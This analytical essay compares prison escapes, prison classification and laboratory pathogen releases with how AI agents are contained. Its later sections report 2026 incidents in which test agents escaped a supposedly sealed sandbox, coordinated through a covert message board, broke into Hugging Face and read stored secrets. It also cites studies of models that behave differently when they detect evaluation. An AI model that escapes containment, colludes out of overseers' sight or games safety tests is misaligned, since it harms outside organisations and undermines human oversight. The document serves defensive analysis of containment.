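Overrides can also serve a purpose. Banning downward overrides might keep some Indigenous people out of Healing Lodges, which base their programmes on Indigenous culture. Indigenous people accounted for 70% of the escapes, and most incidents involving them took place at these lodges. Rather than ban downward overrides, Canada began to require extra approval for minimum-security placements when the risk to the public might be higher. Escapes fell from 17 in the first year to 11 in the last, though numbers this small vary a lot by chance.

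Many people escaped soon after they arrived. Sturrock, Porporino and Johnston's *Literature Review on the Factors Related to Escape from Correctional Institutions*, an older review for the Canadian prison service, describes a similar pattern. In one New York study, half of the escapers had served less than a year, and in two others most had served only three or four months. Family trouble, such as a divorce or a relative's illness, was another common factor. A score based on court records can't account for family trouble that begins after the score is assigned.

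### Grant Hardin's score in Arkansas

Grant Hardin, a former police chief, was serving 80 years for murder and rape in a mainly medium-security prison near Calico Rock. On 25 May 2025 he walked out in a fake uniform he had coloured with marker pens. He had spent six months planning the escape, according to CBS News' *Arkansas escapee "Devil in the Ozarks" spent 6 months planning prison break*. Searchers caught him on 6 June, about a mile and a half from the prison.

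Arkansas assigns inmates to levels from C-2 to C-5, and Hardin's 26 points put him at C-3, or medium. The State Police concluded that he belonged at C-5, the highest level. They blamed software that had added points for only one of his two crimes, according to UALR Public Radio's *New investigation reveals top-down failures behind North Arkansas prison escape* (2025).

Other officials were less sure of the cause. *Lawmakers say Arkansas prison escape occurred because of 'systemic' issues* (Albarado, 2025) reports that the corrections department's chief lawyer tested the system and always got a score that would have sent Hardin to a maximum-security prison. One senator had alleged that Hardin's reclassification after the rape conviction never reached the prison, according to *Lawmakers challenge prison officials over escape of convicted murderer-rapist* (Arkansas Advocate, 2025).

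A review should have caught the error, whatever its cause. Dexter Payne, who runs the state's prisons, told legislators that staff review classifications "at least yearly". But the department's internal report found that nobody had reviewed Hardin's classification since October 2019, when his score should already have ruled out this prison. Payne also expected more misclassified inmates to be found, according to KTLO's *Classification error let Hardin stay in lower security prison before escape* (2025).

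Staff also made serious mistakes on the day. A kitchen supervisor left Hardin alone on a loading dock, and a tower guard let him through the gates without checking who he was. A stricter prison would probably not have given him that job, so holding him at the right level might have prevented this escape even with careless staff.

Hardin's convictions alone called for a higher level, so staff could have placed him correctly without predicting his behaviour. The warden said that he had followed the rules, and his conduct gave little warning, but a clerk who added up the points again might have found the mistake. In Canada, staff saw the assessment's recommendation and chose not to follow it. Approval rules can limit such decisions, but they don't correct a wrong score that everyone accepts.

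### Why a good test flags mostly the wrong people

Even a correct score runs into the base-rate problem: when an event is rare, most of the people whom a fairly good test flags will never do it. Suppose that 1.4% of prisoners escape in a year, as Culp estimated for the United States. A test catches 70% of the future escapers and correctly clears 80% of everyone else. Among 10,000 inmates, it gives these results:

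| | Would escape | Would stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 98 | 1,972 | 2,070 |
| Cleared | 42 | 7,888 | 7,930 |
| Total | 140 | 9,860 | 10,000 |

Only 98 of the 2,070 flagged inmates, or 4.7%, would escape. For half of the flags to be right, the test would have to clear 99% of the inmates who would not escape, while still catching 70% of those who would.

The test has some value, because a flagged inmate is about nine times as likely to escape as a cleared one. But a prison that moved everyone it flagged to stricter custody would move 21 people for each escape it prevented, even if stricter custody always worked. That may be hard to justify if the typical escaper walks away from a camp and the police find him within three days, but it is much easier to justify if the inmate is likely to kill someone.

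Real predictors can be weaker than this invented test. Sturrock and colleagues cite a 1974 study in which 38% of escapers had escaped before, compared with 17% of other inmates. At a base rate of 1.4%, a previous escape raises an inmate's estimated risk to only 3.1%. The other 62% of escapers had no such history.

Researchers also disagree about who is likely to escape. According to Pacific Standard's *Can Prisons Predict Which Inmates Will Try to Escape?*, several studies in the same review found that escapers were more often property offenders, whereas Culp found that people with longer sentences for more violent crimes were more likely to try. The difference may come from mixing walkaways with breakouts. A form that scores only the inmate would also miss the two best predictors of escapes in a 1983 study of Georgia's prisons, which the magazine describes: the average age of a prison's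 whole population, followed by the share of staff who were teachers, caseworkers or psychologists.

The base-rate problem is worse when predicting which AI agents will escape. If one run in 100,000 ended in an escape, a test as good as the invented one would flag about 20,000 of those 100,000 runs and still have a 30% chance of missing the escape. Basing containment levels on capability avoids this problem because it doesn't require predicting escapes, though it still requires measuring what the model can do.

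### Why capability is hard to score

Anthropic has admitted that its capability thresholds were more ambiguous than it expected, and biology is still the clearest example. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model did not reach the next threshold, which covers novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

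For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had teams work on difficult biology problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it. The estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. None of the resulting reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again judged the model to be below the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed the answer. He thinks such decisions are ultimately based on "vibes", and he doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

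A score also describes one version of a model with one set of tools. Without retraining the model, developers can make an agent more capable by adding software that lets it search, run code and work through long tasks. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, such additions remain a key source of progress, and agents with these tools are increasingly useful for designing biological materials. Working with other agents can also increase what an agent can do, which a test of one agent would miss. It therefore makes more sense to score an agent together with its tools and any other agents it works with.

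### When the model suspects a test

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. In one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of cases, according to Ifeng's *AI Has Learned "Mental Arithmetic" and Can Dodge Monitoring?* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

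Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from showing almost no evaluation awareness to nearly matching American models in a few months.

A model can consider that it is in a test and still behave normally, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how far the results are off. Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

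Two other studies suggest that tests could misjudge a model's safety in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, a task with an obvious way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a fall that large could make a model look much safer than it is.

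OpenAI found the opposite bias in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models in safety tests with the same models in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test did not significantly change its results, but telling it what the test was for did, and right and wrong explanations moved the results in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly tended to have the largest gaps between tests and real work.

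A developer therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a fixed allowance for evaluation awareness. These studies measured behavior, but tests of dangerous skills could also be misleading if a model did badly on purpose. Hardin similarly kept to the prison's rules while he prepared to escape. But his convictions were on file however he behaved, while a new model has no past record to check its test results against.

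### Scoring the model or scoring its setting

A developer could base an agent's level on the model's capability or on the sensitivity of its surroundings, and the two methods can give very different levels. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes such a case. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The usual safeguards against hacking were off because AISI wanted to measure the model's full ability. This agent's capability puts it near the top of any scale, since Anthropic had never tested a model better at hacking. But the network was fictional and its data was worthless, so the sensitivity of its surroundings puts it near the bottom.

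However, AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. A low score for the setting would have covered only what was inside the exercise, even though the setting also included everyone the agent could reach online.

The fiction may even have made the agent less careful. AISI researchers later repeated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Interviewing a model is therefore a poor way to choose its containment level.

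People can misjudge the setting too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three in which Claude had a live internet connection during a supposedly offline test. Scoring those settings from their written descriptions would have given the wrong result, so the score has to come from testing the connection itself.

Suppose that a developer scores both the model and its setting from 1 to 5. These invented scores show how much depends on the way it combines them:

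| Agent | Model's capability | Sensitivity of setting | Average | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model in a fictional hacking exercise | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Modest model that runs a company's payroll | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The average puts both agents at level 3, which is too low for either. Each agent's higher score should set its level, although the two need different protection. The hacking model needs a barrier that can withstand a skilled attacker, with no open route to the internet. The payroll agent needs narrow permissions and a person who approves unusual payments. Capability could sensibly set the minimum strength of the outer barrier, and the setting could determine what the agent may access inside it. American federal prisons already use a similar system, with one scale for the prison and another for supervision within it.

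The drawback is that a leading model would need the strongest barrier even to summarise a memo. A developer could make an exception when the model has no tools and can only return text to a person, because it has few ways to act. The model's weights should still be just as well protected, since a thief would get the same weights whatever job the model was doing.

### Margins, reviews and the higher level

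Defenders of levels can accept most of this and reply that a tiered system doesn't need perfectly accurate scores. A developer can set each threshold well below the point where a model becomes dangerous, as Anthropic in effect did when it moved to ASL-3 without proof that its model had crossed the capability threshold.

A safety margin reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. Suppose a prison lowers the bar on the invented test so that it catches 90% of escapers and clears only 60% of the others. It would catch 28 more escapers per 10,000 inmates and flag 2,000 more people. A developer can accept this more easily than a prison can, because a prisoner in the wrong level loses some of his freedom, while an agent in the wrong level mostly wastes its owner's time and money. But nobody can check a margin unless the developer states the threshold, and Mowshowitz found no such statement.

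Frequent review would help with scores that go out of date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release are still necessary but should no longer be the main form of control. It favours releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and renewing their authorisation repeatedly. The Canadian escapes support this approach in one respect, since the weeks after a move seem to be risky. By analogy, a developer should watch an agent most closely just after giving it a new job or new tools.

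Reviews can change a score. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, but by then models had already broken into real systems. The Hardin case also shows that requiring yearly reviews does not ensure they happen. It would be more reliable to block an agent's access automatically on the day its authorisation expires, unless someone has completed the review.

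The best reply is to default to the higher level when in doubt. After its own incident, AISI (2026) stated that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". It paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI tightened internet access and began monitoring tests in real time before resuming. With such a rule, a developer no longer has to predict how a model will behave, and evaluation awareness matters much less. The developer still has to judge how strong the barrier should be, and could get that wrong by underestimating the model's hacking skills.

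If defaulting to the higher level slows everyone down, managers will start to approve overrides, as Canadian officials did, and these may eventually cover the agents that do the most valuable work. An override should therefore expire, as it does in American federal prisons when staff raise an inmate's level for security reasons.

### What would show that placement works

A developer could fairly easily test whether its scores predict incidents. Before each agent starts work, the developer would record the agent's recommended level, its actual level and the reason for any override. It would also record how many runs each group completes, because incident counts alone don't give a rate, which is also the gap in the Canadian figures. If agents with downward overrides caused more incidents per run than other agents at the same level, the overrides were probably a mistake.

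Two teams could also score the same agent independently. If they often disagreed by a whole level, the scores would be too unreliable for deciding how much security an agent needs. A third check is to compare test results with behaviour in real use, which OpenAI has begun to do.

The most informative figure would be the share of serious incidents that come from agents at the lowest levels. If those agents account for half of the runs and half of the serious incidents, even though they have less access and weaker models, the developer has misjudged which agents are safe. If they account for half of the runs but a twentieth of the serious incidents, either the scores are good or the agents had little opportunity to do harm. Testing a random sample of agents from every level in the same sealed sandbox would help distinguish between these two explanations.

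## How staff help and broken procedures let prisoners and pathogens out

Arkansas put Grant Hardin in the wrong prison, but he still needed a guard to open the gates without checking who he was. That was a procedural lapse, meaning a required check that someone skipped, misconfigured or ignored. Investigators have found many such lapses, some going back years, behind escapes from much stricter prisons. In some cases an insider also helped, meaning someone with legitimate access who misused it or was used by others.

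| Escape | Security rating | Help from staff | Main lapses | When staff noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitemoor, 1994 | Special unit for the highest-risk Category A prisoners | None proved | Searches of visitors, cells and property | While the men were still climbing out |
| Parkhurst, 1995 | High security, with Category A prisoners | None proved | Head count, cameras, workshop supervision | After about two hours |
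| Clinton, 2015 | Maximum | Two employees | Bag searches, cell searches, night counts | At a morning bed check, after earlier checks had failed |
| New Orleans, 2025 | Jail with inmates of mixed risk | One employee pleaded guilty | Unstaffed control post, faulty locks | After more than seven hours |

### Whitemoor and Parkhurst

On the evening of 9 September 1994, seven officers were guarding ten prisoners in the Special Security Unit at Whitemoor prison, in eastern England. The unit had its own fence and a five-metre wall inside the main prison's fence and wall, and its staff believed nobody could get out. According to the London Review of Books' *The Escape from Whitemoor Prison on Friday, 9 September 1994*, four officers were playing Scrabble and a fifth was reading.

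Six prisoners, five of them members of the IRA, an armed Irish republican group, crossed the exercise yard with ropes, a ladder and cutting tools. The first fence they cut had no alarm, and the alarm on the second rang in the main prison's control room. By the time staff there telephoned the unit, the men were climbing the outer wall. They shot and wounded an officer. Police and prison staff caught all six within about two hours.

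Sir John Woodcock, a former chief inspector of police, led the inquiry. Staff had stopped compulsory body searches of visitors in 1992 after a complaint, and officials and ministers took 17 months to resolve the issue. Prisoners had hung curtains in the hobbies room, where they probably made their equipment. One prisoner kept at least 300 belongings in 23 boxes, and staff did not complete the required searches. Officers also drove up to 25 miles to collect food that prisoners had ordered, which gave smugglers excellent cover.

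Woodcock never found out how two guns got into the unit, so there is no proof that an officer knowingly helped. He found that the prisoners had intimidated the staff. Mills (1994), in *IRA escape a \`disaster waiting to happen'*, quotes Woodcock as saying that it was at times "difficult to find something being done in accordance with the manuals".

Mills (1994) reported in *Staff at Semtex prison knew of security failings* that a middle-ranking governor raised concerns with managers a month before the escape, after someone smuggled cameras into the unit. But the chief inspector of prisons had been fairly uncritical of how the unit worked, so outside inspection had not exposed the problem.

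Two weeks after Woodcock's report came out, two Category A prisoners and one Category B prisoner escaped from Parkhurst, on the Isle of Wight. Ward (1995), in *\`Chapter of errors' led to Parkhurst escape*, describes how. One had built a steel ladder in an unsupervised workshop, and another had made a key that opened every door, probably by memorising an officer's. They stayed behind in the sports hall after exercise, and nobody noticed that a party of ten had returned as seven. The staff watching the cameras had other duties and no training for the task. The perimeter fence had no alarms, although people had been asking for them for almost 20 years. A dog handler eventually found a hole in the fence, and the men stayed free for five days.

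General Sir John Learmont, who investigated the Parkhurst escape, found that staff had disregarded the prison service's own security manual. Parkhurst had already alarmed the chief inspector so much that he wrote to the head of the service before finishing his visit. According to Hansard (1995), the head of the service assured the Home Secretary that staff had carried out all the inspector's recommendations. More paperwork was unlikely to help, since Learmont's team estimated that a typical local prison received 72,000 sheets of paper from headquarters in 83 working days, or about 870 a day. Parkhurst's governor spent about 50 hours a week on paperwork and two or three hours talking to staff and inmates.

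Woodcock and Learmont each concluded that the escape he investigated would have been just as likely to succeed on any other day. Both prisons had therefore been operating below their official level for some time. England had sorted its prisoners carefully but had not fully specified what each category of prison had to provide. Learmont recommended minimum physical standards for each category of prison, almost 30 years after Mountbatten proposed the categories.

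### Clinton Correctional Facility

Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape* describes the June 2015 escape from Clinton, a maximum-security prison in northern New York, as the first in the prison's 150-year history. Two murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, cut holes in the backs of their cells, found a way through the tunnels below and came out of a manhole in the village.

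Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised the prison's tailor shop, had smuggled in hacksaw blades hidden in frozen hamburger meat. Gene Palmer, a guard, delivered the meat without knowing the blades were inside, according to the Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break* (2016). Palmer also gave Matt pliers and a screwdriver and received paintings in exchange for favours. Cornelius, a former jail officer, adds in *Inmate Ingenuity* that Palmer helped the men avoid metal detectors and warned them about searches.

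Mitchell's help depended on other people's lapses. Officers at the front gate were supposed to search employees' bags but did not, and officials had failed to act on documented allegations that she was having a relationship with Sweat. Insider help and lapses are therefore linked causes, since a bag search might have stopped Mitchell however willing she was to help.

Sweat spent about 85 nights outside his cell working on the escape route. New York's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, found that officers should have made more than 400 checks during that time, and that a single proper one would have ended the plan. WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016) also reports her finding that in March 2015 staff recorded a search of Matt's cell, which was about 48 square feet, but missed an 18½-by-14½-inch hole in the wall. An auditor who looked only at the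 records would have counted that search as done.

If each of the 400 checks had an independent 1% chance of revealing the empty bed, the chance that all 400 would miss it is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation. Officers must have been skipping the checks or doing them in the same inadequate way, so another hundred checks of the same kind would have helped very little.

New York then added cameras, metal detectors and more thorough cell inspections, but security lapses continued. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) reports on surprise inspections at four prisons. At two of them, including Clinton, inspectors found mattresses, alarm clocks and a hammock that officers used to sleep during shifts. Another civilian in Clinton's tailor shop had begun a relationship with an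 inmate and smuggled in food and cash. This time an officer noticed her strange behaviour, and the police arrested her.

### The New Orleans jail

Ten inmates escaped from the Orleans Justice Center on 16 May 2025. They got out of their cells through doors with faulty locks, pulled a toilet off a wall and crawled through the hole behind it. Corrections1, citing the jail's federal monitors, reports that the person assigned to the unit's control post had gone to lunch and nobody had taken over.

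*New Orleans sheriff indicted after investigation into jailbreak, escape of 10 inmates* (Brook) reports that staff took more than seven hours to realise anyone was missing. A jail custodian later pleaded guilty to helping clear the way for the escape and was sentenced to two and a half years, according to *New Orleans jail worker sentenced for helping 10 inmates escape* (Williams, 2026).

The jail was under federal oversight and had moved into a new building in 2015. Fox News reports that in October 2024 it fully complied with only 42% of the measures it had agreed with the Department of Justice. Monitors had also warned about low staffing, poor supervision and a sharp rise in "internal escapes", presumably inmates getting out of their cells or units but not the building. KPEL's *Orleans Jail Escape Casts New Light on Past Federal Warnings* adds that the jail had failed to put high-risk inmates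 in separate high-security units, so a high-risk rating did not necessarily put an inmate behind stronger barriers.

Susan Hutson, the sheriff who ran the jail, blamed defective locks, understaffing and insiders. In spring 2026 a grand jury indicted her on 30 counts, including malfeasance and filing false public records. Prosecutors say her management enabled the escape but do not accuse her of helping the inmates. She was still contesting the charges in October, according to Police1's *Ex-La. sheriff* (2026).

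It is hard to tell how much the jail changed after the escape. Six months later, Axios' *Unclear what's changed since New Orleans' historic jailbreak* (2025) could confirm little more than that some locks had been replaced. The monitors have since reported that staff still leave inmates unsupervised for hours.

### How often do staff help?

No reliable figure seems to exist for the share of escapes in which staff help. Sottile's *Staffing shortages, old facilities, and 'nothing to lose'* quotes Bryce Peterson, the researcher who has tried to count American escapes, as saying that help from friends and relatives is much more common, but it gives no numbers. The New Orleans escape fits his description. Prosecutors charged one jail employee, one other inmate and 14 friends or relatives, though many of these allegedly helped only after the escape.

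Prisoners can also get outside help that bypasses checks on staff. Cornelius describes a kidnapper who cut through four fences at a maximum-security prison in South Carolina in 2017. He had used a smuggled phone to arrange for a drone to deliver his tools. A dummy in his bed gave him an 18-hour head start.

The number of escapes that staff helped with depends on what counts as help. Mitchell smuggled in blades deliberately, Palmer delivered them unknowingly, and the worker in New Orleans went to lunch. Of these three, only Mitchell would count as a deliberate helper, but including carelessness would cover nearly every escape from a secure prison. Investigators also miss some helpers, as they may have at Whitemoor, so the number of proven cases is a minimum.

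A national average could also be misleading, because most escapees walk away from places where they need no help. Suppose 95% of escapes are walkaways without staff help, the other 5% are from secure prisons, and staff help in half of those. Staff would then be involved in only 2.5% of all escapes, but the 50% figure for secure prisons is more relevant to AI companies that worry about employees stealing model weights, since those weights should be behind strong barriers.

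### Understaffing and shortcuts

Several experts told Sottile that human error linked to staff shortages is the most consistent factor in escapes. Joseph Gunja, who has run several federal prisons, described officers who take shortcuts, such as not searching a cell, and inmates who notice and exploit them. Joe Russo, a corrections researcher at the University of Denver, said that tired and overstretched staff become less vigilant. He led a 2019 report that identified insufficient staffing as the main threat to security.

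The mass escape from the New Orleans jail supports this view. The jail had about 60% of the staff it needed, and the sheriff wanted 150 more deputies. Records from the previous five years showed unstaffed tiers, faulty cell locks and inmates wandering unsupervised, according to Cranney and Myers in *Mass escape puts spotlight on New Orleans jail leadership, systemic breakdowns*.

Staff took shortcuts in all four cases, but only one or two involved a clear shortage of staff. Understaffing is a poor explanation for Whitemoor, where seven officers were guarding ten prisoners. Officers at Clinton had time to sleep on duty, at least in 2017. At Parkhurst, the officer who miscounted the prisoners had only ten to count, although the people watching the cameras were overstretched.

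Sheriffs and officers' unions also have an interest in blaming staff shortages, because this supports their requests for money, though they may still be right about many jails. Extra staff will improve security only if somebody makes sure they do the checks.

### Why long quiet periods weaken checks

Staff at the strictest levels hardly ever see an escape, which makes their checks seem pointless. If Clinton had one escape in 150 years, an officer who worked there for 25 years would have about a 15% chance of being employed there when one happened. On a night without an escape, a careful count of prisoners and a careless one give the same result. The careful count takes longer, so officers gradually become careless without anyone deciding to lower the standard.

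Believing that the barrier is secure makes this worse. Woodcock traced the failures at Whitemoor to the beliefs that the unit was escape-proof and that confronting prisoners might start a riot. Strict searches immediately led to arguments, and relaxing them seemed to do no harm. Learmont described a "phoney stability" at Parkhurst, which staff had achieved by letting prisoners control their own daily lives. An expensive building can add to staff's confidence. Mecklenburg prison in Virginia cost $20 million and had the latest security technology, but in 1984 six men escaped from its death row after studying the officers' shifts, habits and even clothing sizes.

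Prisons could counter complacency by planting things for staff to find. A manager could put a dummy in a bed or send an employee to the gate with a hidden hacksaw blade, and record whether anyone notices. These tests would show when checks succeed and measure how well the containment level is working before anyone escapes. They would have to be unpredictable, or staff would be careful only on test days.

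The decline can be avoided. Hansard (1999) records the government's view that the Woodcock and Learmont inquiries greatly improved physical security and changed how staff approached their daily work. Escapes fell significantly afterwards. A government has reasons to praise its own reforms, and better fences may explain more of the fall than better staff habits. Still, Category A escapes have remained very rare, so England has kept its highest level working much better than it did in 1994.

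### Pathogen escapes from laboratories

Biological laboratories also have ranked containment levels, trained staff and rare disasters. Pathogens can't bribe staff or learn their habits, so laboratory accidents show how well procedures work when the thing being contained isn't trying to escape.

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* summarises a review of 309 infections and escapes from 2000 to 2021, involving 51 pathogens. Eight of the incidents were fatal. Procedural errors by staff accounted for 69.3%, or about 214 incidents. Better discipline might not have prevented all of them, because investigators may blame an error when poor equipment or a heavy workload also contributed.

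The review groups the escapes by the pathogen's risk group, not the laboratory's biosafety level. Risk group 3 accounted for 75% of them, risk group 2 for 18.8% and risk group 4, the most dangerous, for 6.6%. These shares are close to 12, 3 and 1 out of 16, so the actual numbers may be very small. The shares don't show which group is riskiest to work with, because they don't account for how much work laboratories do with each.

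Six documented escapes of the SARS virus in the early 2000s came from three laboratories. Four were from a BSL-3 laboratory in China, one was from a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore, and one was from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan, which shows that even the highest containment level can fail. There were 38 BSL-4 laboratories in the world around 2010, while the United States alone had 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories in 2008, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. On those figures, a BSL-4 laboratory was at least 18 times as likely as a BSL-3 laboratory to have had an escape. But that estimate rests on one BSL-4 case, and most BSL-3 laboratories probably never handled SARS.

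Laboratories seem to keep better records of minor failures than prisons do. From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories sent the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention 639 reports of possible releases. Only 11 of these involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. Investigators therefore have about 58 reports to learn from for every infection.

Canada requires laboratories to report incidents. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) analysed 928 reports from 2016 to 2022. It confirmed that 361 of the incidents had exposed someone to a pathogen or toxin and that 355 had not. It also examined the root causes of the exposures.

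Experience does not reliably prevent accidents. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years. This doesn't show that experienced staff are more careless than beginners, because they may do more of the risky work. Six of the nine infections were with salmonella or *E. coli*, common germs that laboratories usually handle at the lower containment levels.

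### What famous failures can't tell us

The prison cases show that staff at a maximum-security prison can miss checks for months, and that an employee can bring in the tools inmates need to break through its walls. One case is enough to show that each failure is possible. But governments hold large inquiries mainly after frightening escapes, and don't produce similar reports on prisons where nothing happened. The inquiries therefore can't show how common either failure is, or how much a lapse raises the risk of an escape.

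Suppose that 10 prisons have a serious escape, and investigators find careless searches at 9 of them. Another 1,000 prisons have no escape. The meaning of the investigators' finding depends on how many of those 1,000 are also careless:

| Careless prisons among the 1,000 | Escape rate if careless | Escape rate if careful | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 9 in 809, or 1.1% | 1 in 201, or 0.5% | About 2 |
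| 100 | 9 in 109, or 8.3% | 1 in 901, or 0.1% | About 74 |

The inquiry would read the same in both cases. New York's surprise inspections are useful because they covered prisons that had not just had a famous escape. Inspectors found sleeping equipment at two of the four, which suggests that serious lapses may be common. If they are, the first row is closer to the truth. But four prisons are too few to be confident, and inspectors did not choose them at random.

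Laboratory data have a similar weakness. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, no existing list is complete, partly because the original reports depend on people disclosing their own accidents. Someone who breaks a rule and doesn't get ill can easily leave it unreported.

### Records that would settle the question

To find out how much each route contributes, prison systems would need to record every escape, failed attempt and discovered plan in the same way. Each record should include the inmate's recommended and actual security levels, the barriers he got past, any help from staff or outsiders, and how long he was missing. It should also allow several causes for one escape, since the Clinton escape was both an insider case and a search failure.

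Researchers would also need the same information about checks from ordinary days. They could choose shifts at random, including at prisons without escapes, and compare the written log with camera footage. If the log shows five counts and the footage shows two, the prison has a problem even if no one has escaped. Researchers could then compare escapes per inmate-year at each level between prisons that do more of their checks and prisons that do fewer. This would show how much those checks matter.

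Such records depend on staff telling the truth, and fear of punishment may keep them from doing so. Learmont advised against a disciplinary inquiry at Parkhurst because it might break the resolve of the remaining staff, while Louisiana prosecuted the sheriff. Some employees at Clinton refused to cooperate even though the Inspector General offered them immunity. Automatic logs and unannounced tests would therefore be more reliable than confessions, especially for finding which checks staff skip when nothing has gone wrong.

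## How AI agents left their test environments in 2026

AI companies can automatically log every step their agents take, whereas prisons mostly lack such records. In 2026, these logs showed that agents had reached the internet from tests that developers believed were sealed, and had then broken into real organisations. Often nobody noticed for weeks or months.

Most of these agents were taking tests of hacking skill. In a common type, called capture-the-flag, the tester hides secret text on another machine, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Developers usually run these tests without the filters that block hacking in their public products, because they want to measure the most a model can do. The sandbox is then almost the only protection for everyone outside the test.

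### The warnings OpenAI missed

In July OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated". Its agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through a shared service inside the company's network, an internal copy of a product called Artifactory, which fetched packages from outside. The agents escaped through this service. OpenAI later published a dated account of the incident, which outsiders can use to count the chances staff had to stop it.

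The first known sign came on 20 April, when an agent wrote a file of its own to the service. On 8 May an agent in training was asked to fill in a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent could not reach Google Drive. The agent tried and failed to get online through the service, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later another agent needed a missing file and deliberately left a note asking for it. Other agents soon found the notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. They did not need to hack the service, because OpenAI had given them a shared password to it.

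By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, partly by using information from the board. At about the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and some internet access that the rules did not allow. Green reported that the team did nothing about the board.

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. The next day, a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the scan to the test and saw that the agents were passing messages through the service and using it to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

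The activity continued for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July. Staff then discovered how much control the agents had. They took the service offline, blocked the flaw, withdrew the shared password and built a fresh copy. But the incident response leaders did not realise how important the message board was, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and built a new board by a different method. Two days later, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' access keys exposed in public data and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed keys and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code in 41 places in its production system and download four private code repositories. They went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. According to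 The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or roughly five a minute.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July other agents, using material left behind by earlier ones, got deep into OpenAI's own infrastructure. An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI connected its tests to the attack only on 20 July, when staff found Hugging Face keys among files the agents had saved elsewhere.

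Early coverage said OpenAI took a week or more to recognise its own agents' work. The delay was eight weeks if counted from around 26 May, when staff noticed the internet access. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signs. It also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed, which checks agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but an alert might not have been enough, because staff had one on 27 June, understood roughly what had caused it, and let the agents continue.

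### What 1,200 agents did together

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its hacking filters off.

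OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never used the board. If there were 20,000, for example, about 6% used it. But over 90% of the agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined the attack. Whether an agent took part therefore depended heavily on whether it found the others.

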